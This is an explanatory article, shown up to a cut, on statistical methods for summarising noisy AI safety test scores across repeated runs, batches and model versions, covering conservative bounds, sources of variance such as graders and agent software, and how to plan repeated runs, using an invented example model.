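# Combining noisy AI safety test results across model versions and evaluation batches

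## What is being summarised and what a conservative value means

A safety test of a language model consists of a fixed list of prompts and a rule for judging the responses. Some of the prompts might ask for help with fraud or a weapon. The model responds to each prompt, and a grader (a person, a set of coded rules or a second language model) decides whether each response is safe. The score is the percentage of responses that the grader marks safe, so a model that gives 192 safe responses to 200 prompts scores 96%.

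The same test on the same model can easily give 96 one day and 93 another. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that draws a refusal once may draw a usable answer the next time. Outputs still vary when the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, is turned down to zero, for instance because of how a provider's servers group incoming requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A grader that is itself a language model adds further variation. Evaluators therefore repeat the test, which leaves them with several scores when they wanted one.

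Summarising the results as a single value matters most when a decision depends on it, such as whether to release the model. That value should be conservative, meaning that when the results are uncertain, it should err towards rating the model less safe than it is. However, no calculation can correct for a test that measures the wrong thing. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that many safety measurements are proxies for the risk people care about. For example, testers have to assess whether a model would help with a biological attack without carrying one out.

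### Runs, batches and versions

A run is one pass of a model through the whole prompt set, with one response to each prompt. A replicate is a repeat of a run under the same conditions. A batch is a set of runs made in one session with the same test software, grader version and infrastructure. A model version is one fixed set of weights and settings, such as a training checkpoint or a public release. Published guides use different words for some of these terms. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a single test with its success criteria a "task" and one attempt at it a "trial", while the International Network uses "testing run" for a whole set of different tests.

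The batch needs a name because test conditions change between sessions, sometimes unintentionally. METR (2026), an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, re-estimated its results for existing models after changing both its tasks and its infrastructure, and got different figures. It attributed most of the difference to the new tasks and to random noise during a run, and a relatively small share to the infrastructure.

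The numbers from here on are for an invented model, version A. It answers 200 prompts in each run, and there are five batches of four runs, for a total of 20 runs and 4,000 responses.

| Batch | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 97 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| 2 | 93 | 94 | 92 | 93 | 93 |
| 3 | 97 | 96 | 98 | 97 | 97 |
| 4 | 94 | 95 | 95 | 96 | 95 |
| 5 | 94 | 93 | 95 | 94 | 94 |

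The grand mean, the average of the five batch means, is 95. In total the grader marked 3,800 responses safe and 200 unsafe.

### Mean, variance and standard error

The variance measures how far single results lie from their mean. The scores in the first batch lie 0, 1, −1 and 0 points from their mean of 96. The squares of those distances add up to 2, and dividing by 3, one less than the number of runs, gives a variance of 0.67. (Dividing by 3 instead of 4 corrects for the fact that scores lie a little closer to their own average than to the true one.) The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 0.82. It is in points, like the scores, and is roughly how far from the batch mean one expects a run to fall. All five batches happen to have the same spread.

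The five batch means have a standard deviation of 1.58, about twice the scatter of 0.82 between runs. If runs only scattered at random, four-run averages would have a standard deviation of only about 0.41. Something in version A's data seems to move all the runs in a batch up or down together. Within-batch variance is the scatter of replicate runs inside one batch, and between-batch variance is how much the true mean differs from batch to batch, beyond that scatter.

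The standard error is the standard deviation of an average. It describes how far the calculated mean would typically land from the true mean if someone repeated the whole exercise. For n independent results, it equals their standard deviation divided by √n. The five batch means give 1.58/√5 = 0.71. An analyst who treated the 20 runs as independent would divide their overall standard deviation, 1.62, by √20 and get 0.36. This is about half as large, but it understates the error because the four runs in each batch share whatever pushed that batch up or down.

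*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises evaluators to report the mean with its standard error, and gives the usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the mean. This interval guards against error in both directions. Safety decisions mostly need protection in one direction, so a one-sided bound suits them better. A 95% lower confidence bound is calculated by a method that would give a value below the true mean in 95% of repetitions of the whole exercise. The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is stricter, because the true mean would fall below it in only 2.5% of repetitions. These percentages describe how often the method works over many repetitions, not the probability that a particular bound is right.

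### Which way caution points

A higher score is better for version A, so the conservative value is a lower bound on the share of safe responses. Someone who reports the same results as a 5% failure rate needs an upper bound instead. The two bounds are equivalent, because if at least L% of responses are safe, at most (100 − L)% are failures.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are easier to get wrong, because a low score feels like the modest one to report, as it would on an exam. For a cautious reader, the upper end of the estimate matters more. In a 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, METR estimated the length of software task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The best estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then projected progress six months ahead and took the 97.5th percentile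 of its projections, which was 13 hours 25 minutes. It argued that even 20 hours would fall short of what a model would need to cause a catastrophe by the routes it was studying.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the European Union's code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, takes a similar approach but does not prescribe a calculation. Companies that sign it agree to apply a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for uncertainty in the assessment, including the possibility that a test failed to draw out everything the model can do. Developers choose the size of the margin and must justify it.

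### Four questions behind one number

As a description of the 20 runs that took place, 95 is beyond dispute. The doubts start when somebody uses it to say something about runs that nobody has made. The International Network recommends choosing the statistic to fit the purpose, with mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk, and it calls summary statistics "insufficient on their own". (Its guide is about tests of ability and leaves tests of behaviour out of scope, but the advice carries over.) Average pass rates can also "flatten important nuances", in the words of the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's testing body. For version A, a reader might want the summary to answer any of these:

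1. What is the long-run mean score on these 200 prompts?
2. What will the next batch score?
3. What score will nearly all future batches exceed?
4. What would the model score on new prompts of the same kind?

The long-run mean is the value the average would settle on if evaluators kept adding batches forever. It is uncertain only because the number of batches is limited to five, and each further batch reduces the uncertainty. A lower confidence bound is the right tool here, and would suit a developer who wants to know whether version A's typical behaviour on the prompt set clears some threshold.

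If a regulator will repeat the test once next month, a developer who wants to know what to expect needs a prediction bound, a value that the result of one future batch will exceed with a stated probability. ASTM International, a standards body, explains that an interval for a single future observation is always wider than one for the mean, because the scatter of the new observation adds to the error in the estimated mean. If s² is the variance of the batch means, the error in the mean has variance s²/n, and the error in predicting one more batch has variance s² + s²/n. For version A, the corresponding standard deviations are 0.71 and 1.73 points. Further testing can reduce the 0.71 towards zero but not the 1.73, because most of that is the ordinary spread of batches.

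If a company reruns the test every week for two years, some of the hundred or so batches will be unlucky, and a bound that holds for one batch will fail for others. The company needs a tolerance bound, which a stated share of all future batches will exceed, with stated confidence. Minitab's *What is a tolerance interval?*, a page of documentation for statistics software, gives the example of a manufacturer who measures 30 parts and concludes with 95% confidence that 99% of all parts are between 5 and 8 millimetres wide. The 99% is the share of parts within that range, and the 95% confidence allows for the possibility that the sample may by chance have been more uniform than the factory's output as a whole. Five batches give only a rough estimate of how much future batches will vary, so the allowance for a misleading sample has to be large for version A, and at the usual settings the tolerance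 bound is lower than the prediction bound for a single batch.

The analysis so far keeps the 200 prompts fixed, but users will send others. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of test items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to them. The two can differ because some prompts are harder than others. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. A new sample of 200 prompts might contain more of the hard ones, which would lower the score even if the model hadn't changed.

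Miller treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger population, and splits the variance of the score into a part due to which questions were drawn and a part due to randomness in the answers. Repeating the test reduces only the second part. For a single run with safe-or-unsafe grades, his formula for the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the safe share and n is the number of prompts. A run on 200 freshly drawn prompts with a safe share of 0.95 has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/200), or about 1.5 points. Runs within one of version A's batches scatter by only 0.82 points, because they all use the same 200 prompts and so their scatter leaves out the variance due to which prompts were drawn.

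This distinction can change a verdict, because some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, a summary from NIST, the American standards institute that published Keller and colleagues' work. Confusing the two can also make intervals needlessly wide, since the common simple-average calculation of the standard error is valid for new questions of the same kind but overstates the uncertainty for the fixed set. Even a bound for new prompts of the same kind gives no assurance about attempts to trick the model out of its safeguards if none of the 200 prompts is such an attempt.

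These distinctions all apply outside AI too. *Statistical Intervals* (Hahn and Meeker, 1991), a handbook for practitioners, treats confidence, prediction and tolerance intervals separately and includes a section on which one to use.

A report that gives only "95%" for version A is ambiguous. The figure could be the mean score, the confidence level of a one-sided or two-sided bound, or the share of future batches that a tolerance bound covers. Even "safe at 95% confidence" doesn't specify what the confidence is about, so a reader who cares about new prompts will assume it applies to new prompts.

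### Why not take the lowest score?

The lowest score is a poor conservative summary because it depends on how many runs the evaluators do. Version A's lowest score fell from 95 after the first batch to 92 after the second, which is also the lowest of all 20 scores, even though the model had not changed. If scores were independent draws from a bell curve with a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 1.6, the lowest of 4 runs would average about 93.4, the lowest of 20 about 92.0 and the lowest of 100 about 91.0. A developer who tested less would therefore tend to report a higher score. By contrast, a proper lower confidence bound tends to rise with more batches, because the standard error shrinks and the bound moves closer to the mean.

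Anthropic's guide describes a similar effect in pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds in three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time. Similarly, the lowest score stays above a threshold only if every run does, so it is more likely to fall below the threshold as runs are added.

The lowest observation can still be useful if it is reported with its confidence level. JMP, another statistics program, can use an ordered observation such as the lowest as a tolerance bound, and it calculates the actual confidence level. The confidence that at least 95% of future results will exceed the lowest of n independent results is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. With 20 results this is 64%, and reaching 95% requires 59 results. Version A's runs are not independent, and the confidence for its five batch means is only 23%. Methods that don't assume a bell curve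 generally need more data. In an example with 22 measurements, Luko and Brown say the same 95% confidence would require 39 for a prediction interval and 46 for a tolerance interval.

Picking the highest result goes wrong in the same way, as METR showed in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It scored a hypothetical agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had done. This composite had a time horizon of about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for the model itself. METR used the figure only to check how long a horizon its tasks could measure, and warned that it was biased well upward because it uses the result of whichever agent "got 'luckiest'" on each task.

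## Where the variation comes from and how large it is

Version A's 20 scores range from 92 to 98 and its batch means from 93 to 97, but we can't tell why from the scores alone. Seven factors can affect the result of a safety test, and how each one contributes to the variance depends on when it changes. Factors that change from run to run add to the within-batch variance, and evaluators can average out their effect by making more runs. Factors that change only between sessions shift every run in a batch together, so more runs in the same batch don't help. A factor that never changes, such as a grader that is always too lenient, doesn't add to the within-batch or between-batch variance, however wrong it makes the score.

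| Source | How it acts | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of outputs | The model picks its words partly at random | Within batches, with every response |
| Choice of prompts | Some prompts are harder to handle safely than others | Only when evaluators replace prompts |
| Wording | Rephrasing a prompt can change the response, and rephrasing the grader's instructions can change the verdict | Between batches, if somebody edits the text |
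| Grader | Graders draw the line in different places, and the same grader can be inconsistent | Within batches through inconsistency, between batches through a new grader |
| Agent software | Tools, step limits and simulated users affect what the model gets to do | Between batches, when somebody updates the software |
| Infrastructure | Servers round numbers differently, run out of memory or cut responses short | Within batches through random faults, between batches through new settings |
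| Time | Server traffic, hosted models and live websites change from day to day | Mostly between batches |

Some of the largest measurements come from coding tests, which automatically check whether a model has solved a programming task. These tests measure ability, so their results need some interpretation before they apply to safety.

### Sampling of outputs

A model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can get different responses on different runs. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this changes a safety verdict. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each responded to 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (a seed is the number that sets the random choices). A second language model graded all 70,080 responses as refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to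 28% of the requests received more than one verdict across the 20 responses.

Larsen also measured how often a single response matched the majority verdict. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, one response matched the majority of all 20 in 92.5% of cases. Those 20 responses span four temperatures, whereas most benchmarks use one. A single response matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, but only 90.3% at temperature 1.0. The three-way grading also makes the verdicts look less stable than a safe-or-unsafe grade like version A's would. Across the four models, 24.9% of requests drew mixed verdicts, but this fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as unsafe and 11.4% when it counted as safe.

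Unstable verdicts on individual prompts have a limited effect on a run's score, because the score averages over all the prompts and the flips partly cancel. Suppose that version A always handles 185 of its 200 prompts safely, always fails on 5, and fails half the time on each of the remaining 10. Its mean score is 95. The number of failures among the 10 uncertain prompts has a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.6 prompts. This equals 0.8 points on the score, about as much as the runs in each batch scatter. If each of the 200 prompts failed 5% of the time instead, the mean would still be 95, but the runs would scatter by 1.5 points.

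Larsen's results look more like the first case, with the instability concentrated in a few kinds of request. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 verdicts agreed. By that measure, 89.3% of the 112 requests for copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

The largest study of run-to-run variation, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), covers coding agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a file editor. The researchers tested 12 combinations of three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They ran each combination ten times, making 60,000 attempts in total. For each combination, the best and worst runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. With bell-curve data, the range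 of ten results is about three standard deviations wide, so ten runs in one of version A's batches would typically span about 2.5 points, near the low end of the study's results.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation in either study. One of the coding models, Qwen3-32B, still scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. Runs of the same task usually diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens (words or parts of words), and each later step then built on different text. In Larsen's data, Llama gave five identical responses to 73.4% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Larsen thinks the likely cause is rounding in the arithmetic of graphics processors.

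A higher temperature can make single responses less predictable without changing the average. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a test of AI agents by members of the International Network, with tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information. South Korea's institute tested one agent five times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1 and found no significant difference in the share of tasks it handled safely. But in the same exercise, one of two models did worse on hacking tasks as the temperature rose.

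### Choice of prompts

Every run uses the same 200 prompts, so the choice of prompts adds no variation to version A's scores until evaluators replace some of them.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated the sources of variation in scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Messing put 200 questions to three models in four wordings, at three temperatures and eight times each, and split the variance of the mean score between these factors. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Repeating the same questions barely improved the estimate.

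DeepSWE-preview, another model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved an average of 31.4% of the coding tasks with one of the agent programs. Miller's formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a single run on 500 freshly drawn tasks. The scores from the ten actual runs, all on the same tasks, had a standard deviation of 1.0 point, so an estimate based on the reruns alone would capture less than half the uncertainty.

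For safety tests, the mix of topics may affect scores the most. Copyright requests drew full compliance 45.9% of the time in Larsen's data, more than any other category. Doubling the number of copyright requests in a prompt set would lower the score, but that drop might not matter to a reader worried about weapons.

### Wording

Rephrasing a question usually makes little difference to accuracy as long as the model still gives an answer that can be scored. The four wordings in Messing's MMLU experiment gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses hit the length limit before they reached an answer. Messing excluded it because it changed the answer format as well as the phrasing. Including it and scoring the unfinished responses as wrong would have raised wording's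 share of the variance to 70%.

Deliberate prompt design can change scores more than rephrasing does. In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean government teams all tested Llama-3.1 405B, a large open model. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the model scored 82.7 out of 100 on a reading-comprehension test when run by the American team, 73.3 when run by the British team and 77.5 when run by the Singaporean team. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions. The British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions, and the Singaporean team added four worked examples. These were tests of ability, and the network says it chose them to compare methods, not to learn about safety.

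The closest safety evidence comes from translation, an extreme kind of rewording. Seah and colleagues report results for 156 agent tasks in each of nine languages. Depending on the language, one model handled between about 33% and 57% of the tasks safely, and another between 14% and 35%. Language probably explains only part of this variation, because different people graded different languages, some of the translated tools broke, and each model attempted each task only once per language.

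### The grader

Messing's second experiment, on safety, suggests that the grader is the largest source of error. It uses AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which funded the work. Four chat models each responded to 36 prompts, giving 141 responses after Messing dropped three. Three language models graded these responses using five versions of the grading instructions. The responses stayed the same, so the experiment didn't measure how much the tested models' outputs vary when the same prompt is repeated.

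Some graders were consistently stricter than others, which accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the mean score. Another 16.7% came from graders disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4% from instructions affecting graders differently. Differences between responses within the same hazard category accounted for 20.8%. The wording of the instructions by itself accounted for less than 0.5%.

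That last figure means only that rephrasing the instructions hardly moved the score averaged over three graders. With a single grader, no others offset its reaction to the new wording, so the 12.4% counts as well.

If Messing's projections are right, most safety tests need more graders and fewer repeats. Using three graders and three versions of the instructions instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Adding only graders would reduce it by less, because part of the reduction comes from the extra versions. Going up to five versions and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. At the original budget, evaluators could still cut the standard error by 9% by grading fewer responses with more graders.

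Three graders are a small sample for judging how much graders differ. The combined share of the three grader-related parts was 73% with all three graders, and ranged from 68% to 83% when Messing left out one grader at a time. Adding graders can't fix an error that they all share.

Larsen's data show the effect of changing graders in percentage points rather than as a share of the variance. Two graders, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the same 35,005 responses from two of the models and agreed on 89.1% of them. Llama classed 87.0% of the responses as refusals and Claude 80.4%, so an evaluator who switched from Llama to Claude between batches would see a drop of 6.6 points with no change in the tested models. If partial help counts as safe, the figures are 94.4% and 91.7%, and the drop is 2.7 points. Version A's best and worst batches are 4 points apart, so a change of grader could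 account for much or all of that gap.

A single grader also adds some noise within a batch. Larsen compared pairs of identical responses and found that Claude's verdicts differed 0.44% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of the time for Qwen 2.5. This kind of noise averages out over many responses.

Model graders agree with people more often on some kinds of judgment than on others, and the difference is large. In the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, model graders judged whether an agent's whole course of action was safe. One disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than the humans.

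Singapore's and South Korea's institutes later gave a grader narrow factual questions, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password for software). Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) report in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that the grader agreed with people on 99.3% of the questions in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in South Korea's. Correcting a score for the remaining disagreement is a separate step that belongs with reporting the results.

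### Agent software

A model needs agent software, also known as a scaffold or harness, to send an email or open a file. This software gives the model tools, passes the results back and controls when the run stops. It should stay the same within a batch, so its effects appear as differences in results between batches or between organisations.

Baek and colleagues' study is the most direct safety evidence. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes agreed on 12 everyday office tasks in which an agent could leak private information, such as writing a welcome email from files that also contain passwords. They tested the same three models, with the same grader and ten runs per task, but each institute built its own software. In Singapore's version, a simulated user talked with the agent directly, while in South Korea's, the agent had to call a tool to ask the user something. The table gives the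 share of runs that met every safety criterion.

| Tasks designed by | Model | Singapore's software | South Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Closed model 1 | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| Singapore | Closed model 2 | 100% | 98.3% |
| Singapore | Open model | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| South Korea | Closed model 1 | 46.4% | 40.0% |
| South Korea | Closed model 2 | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| South Korea | Open model | 36.5% | 38.0% |

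The gaps range from 1.5 to 7.5 points. Baek and colleagues take them as a sign of how hard it is to reproduce results with independently built software. But chance could explain much of the gaps in this table, because each percentage is based on at most 60 runs. A percentage near 50% from 60 independent runs has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

The software had a clearer effect on whether the agents completed their tasks correctly. On Singapore's tasks, the second closed model was both fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of runs with Singapore's software and 35.0% with South Korea's. The model was almost always safe with either, so nearly all of the gap came from mistakes it made in doing the tasks.

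This matters for safety because an agent that gets stuck early never reaches the point where it could leak anything. The institutes marked a safety criterion as not applicable in such cases. For the open model on South Korea's tasks, they did this for 2.5% of the criteria under Singapore's software and 19.1% under South Korea's. If they had counted those criteria as passed, poorer agent software would have made the model look safer.

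Coding tests show larger effects. Devstral-2, the third model in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, solved about 64% of the tasks with one agent program and about 35% with the other. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models at Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six agent programs. The effect of the agent program varied from model to model, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published error bars, which reflect only reruns of the same tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking, but no pair remained separated once Messing included the variation due to the agent program.

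Scores depend on a test's code even when the test involves no agents. In the 2024 joint test, Singapore first scored Llama-3.1 405B at 89.9% on grade-school maths problems, while Britain got 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the teams shared their code and logs and traced the differences to how the software extracted answers and how long it let the model reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. The British and American teams had reported margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points, but a reader could not have told from those margins that Singapore's first score was about 6 points too low.

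### Infrastructure

Infrastructure mattered relatively little in METR's re-estimate, but it can matter more when memory is tight. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports results from Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, agent software and tasks. The strictest setting shut down an attempt as soon as it exceeded the memory or processing power specified for the task. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher in the setting with no limit.

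Increasing resources to about three times the specified amount mainly prevented crashes. The share of attempts that ended in an infrastructure error fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate barely moved, since most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Increasing resources further in effect made the test easier, because agents could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. Errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, and the success rate rose by almost 4 points.

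The size of the effect depends on the tasks. SWE-bench problems need less memory, and when Anthropic's engineers gave agents up to five times the usual amount on 227 of them, the score rose by only 1.54 points.

### From coding tests to safety tests

The causes of variation in coding tests also exist in safety tests, but their effects may differ in size. A task adds to the variation between runs only if the model sometimes passes it and sometimes fails, which is true of many coding tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that DeepSWE-preview, run with one of the agent programs, solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% all five times, so more than a third had mixed results. A chat model that scores 95% on refusals usually has far fewer prompts with mixed results. The swings of 2.2 to 6.0 points therefore probably overstate the variation in a test like version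 A's. They may be about right for agent safety tests such as the one by Baek and colleagues, where often close to half of the runs were fully safe.

Crashes can also shift safety scores in the opposite direction from coding scores. A coding test counts a crash as a failure, but a safety test may count it as a success because the agent did nothing harmful. Strict memory limits like those in Anthropic's experiment could make an agent look safer by stopping it halfway through a harmful task.

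Tests of dangerous capabilities are the most similar to coding tests, because both measure whether the model can do something. In the hacking part of the exercise by Seah and colleagues, two models made ten attempts at each of 79 tasks, and one had mixed results on 49% of the tasks and the other on 57%. In these tests, a crash or a tight memory limit makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

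### Time

Scores may also change from day to day even when nobody has changed the test. Busy servers respond more slowly, so an agent may run out of time. A company may update a hosted model or grader without telling its users. Some tests rely on live services; in South Korea's, for example, agents posted messages to a real Slack workspace.

Few studies seem to have measured this. Anthropic reports that its pass rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but calls the observation anecdotal and hasn't quantified it. None of the other studies described here repeated an unchanged test on a schedule to see how far the results drift. Anthropic suggests running tests at several times and on several days, and notes that outside evaluators, unlike a model's developer, can't easily reserve hardware for themselves.

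For now, evaluators have to estimate the drift from their own batches, which only works if the batches are far enough apart in time for conditions to change. If evaluators had run all five of version A's batches in one afternoon, the batch means might have been much closer together, and the between-batch variance would have looked smaller than it is.

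## Planning the repeated runs

Version A's evaluators could have collected the same 4,000 responses by making all 20 runs in one afternoon, making one run on each of 20 days, or writing 800 prompts and using each one five times. The best plan depends on how much results vary between prompts, between days, and between runs on the same day, so evaluators need at least rough estimates of all three before they start.

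### The variance of a mean score

Count a safe response as 100 and an unsafe one as 0. Each response then differs from the long-run mean by the sum of three deviations, due to its prompt, its session and the random choice of words. With P prompts, B batches and R runs per batch, the mean score averages over P prompts, B sessions and P × B × R responses. Averaging n independent deviations divides their variance by n, and the variances of independent deviations add up:

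variance of the mean = σ²(prompts)/P + σ²(batches)/B + σ²(responses)/(P × B × R)

Here σ²(prompts) is the variance of the prompts' true safe rates, σ²(batches) is the between-batch variance, and σ²(responses) is the average variance of repeated responses to the same prompt within a batch. R appears only in the last term, so more runs in the same batch never reduce the between-batch part. (The formula assumes that a bad session lowers the score on all prompts equally. If it hurts some prompts more than others, there is a further term with the divisor P × B.)

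We can estimate each part of the variance from version A's data. The within-batch variance is 0.67 for a run of 200 prompts, so σ²(responses) is about 133. The five batch means have a variance of 2.5. Run noise accounts for 0.67/4 = 0.17 of that, leaving 2.33 for σ²(batches). A safe-or-unsafe response with a safe share of 0.95 has a total variance of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, or 475 squared percentage points. Subtracting the other two parts leaves about 340 for σ²(prompts).

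For a question about only these 200 prompts, the prompt term does not apply. The variance is then 2.33/5 + 133/4,000 = 0.50, so the standard error is 0.71, the same as when calculated directly from the batch means. For new prompts of the same kind, the prompt term adds 340/200 = 1.70 to the variance, and the standard error rises to 1.48. The table applies the formula to other ways of collecting 4,000 responses.

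| Prompts | Batches | Runs per batch | Standard error, same prompts | Standard error, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 20 | 1.54 | 2.02 |
| 200 | 5 | 4 | 0.71 | 1.48 |
| 200 | 10 | 2 | 0.52 | 1.40 |
| 200 | 20 | 1 | 0.39 | 1.36 |
| 800 | 5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

Spreading the runs over more sessions helps most if the question is about the same prompts, while a longer prompt list helps most if it is about new prompts. Doing twenty runs in one session is the worst plan for both questions, and it gives no estimate of the between-batch variance.

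Extra runs within a batch reduce the standard error only slightly. With five batches, raising the number of runs per batch from four to infinity would lower the standard error from 0.71 to 0.68. Cutting it from four to one would eliminate three-quarters of the runs and raise the standard error only to 0.77. Two runs per batch are still worthwhile because the difference between them shows how much results vary when nothing has changed.

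### Clustered standard errors and power

Much of current practice goes back to Miller's paper, which applied standard tools for planning experiments to language model tests. One of these tools is the clustered standard error, which is used when prompts come in related groups. A safety test might contain ten versions of the same request for malware, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others, so the ten responses contain less information than responses to ten unrelated requests.

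Miller's formula starts from the ordinary variance of the mean. For every pair of questions in the same group, it multiplies the two scores' deviations from the overall mean. It then divides the sum of these products by the square of the number of questions and adds the result to the variance. If scores in a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. For an Anthropic model, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages.

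The runs in a batch also form a group. Applied to version A's 20 runs, the formula gives a standard error of 0.64, much closer to the correct 0.71 than the 0.36 from treating the runs as independent. The estimate is still too low because the formula works best with many groups, and this version has only five.

Miller's other planning tool is the power calculation, which gives the number of questions needed to detect a difference of a chosen size. For two models that answer the same questions, the number is

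n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

where δ is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on one question. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With V = 1/9, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 970 questions. V includes answer noise, which shrinks with repeated answers. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to about 7.5.

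The calculation has no term for batches, so anyone planning a test like version A's has to add one. Suppose that a developer wants the 95% lower confidence bound to exceed 94, and that the true mean is 95. For an 80% chance of success, the standard error can be at most 1/(1.645 + 0.84), or 0.40 points. A planner who knew only the within-batch variance would conclude that five runs are enough. With the between-batch variance included, the developer needs 16 batches of four runs, 17 batches of two, or 19 batches of one. The last plan takes 19 runs and the first takes 64. (All three need a batch or two more in practice, because the variances are themselves estimates.)

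Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, notes that Inspect, a widely used open-source test framework, averages repeated answers to each question before computing the standard error. This handles repeats correctly but does not account for differences between sessions.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise with fewer runs, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test and can turn noise that repeated runs would average out into differences between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples.

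### How much repetition can gain

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the gain from repeated runs on coding problems. They gave 16 models from five providers 100 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, using two prompt wordings per problem and five runs per wording. The site's judge marked each program as accepted or not. One model's responses to one problem were missing, so the researchers dropped that problem for all models, leaving 99 problems and 15,840 graded runs.

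A common shortcut is to treat the 99 × 5 = 495 results for a model as independent and compute one interval from them. This interval was about half as wide as it should have been for performance on new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for performance on the same 99 problems. For GPT-4.1, it was 8.6 points wide, whereas the correct intervals were 18.2 points wide for new problems and 4.1 points wide for the same 99. In simulations based on three of the models, the shortcut's 95% interval contained the true mean for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

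The reason is that five attempts at the same problem mostly have the same result. On average across the models, 79.7% of problems were solved all five times or failed all five times. The median intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between problems, was 0.74. This correlation inflates the variance of an average by a factor called the design effect, which for R runs equals 1 + (R − 1) × the intraclass correlation. Here it is 1 + 4 × 0.74, or about 4, so an interval for new problems must be about √4 = 2 times as wide as the one the shortcut gives.

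Differences between problems also limit what repetition can achieve, because more runs reduce only the response noise. Even infinitely many runs could reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1 + σ²(responses)/σ²(problems). This limit ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34, so unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were too close to separate. Version A's estimates give a similar limit, 1 + 133/340 = 1.39, which would narrow an interval for new prompts by at most 15%.

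If new problems cost nothing to write, the best plan is to run each one once and spend the rest of the budget on more problems. They usually do cost something, and Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of repeats:

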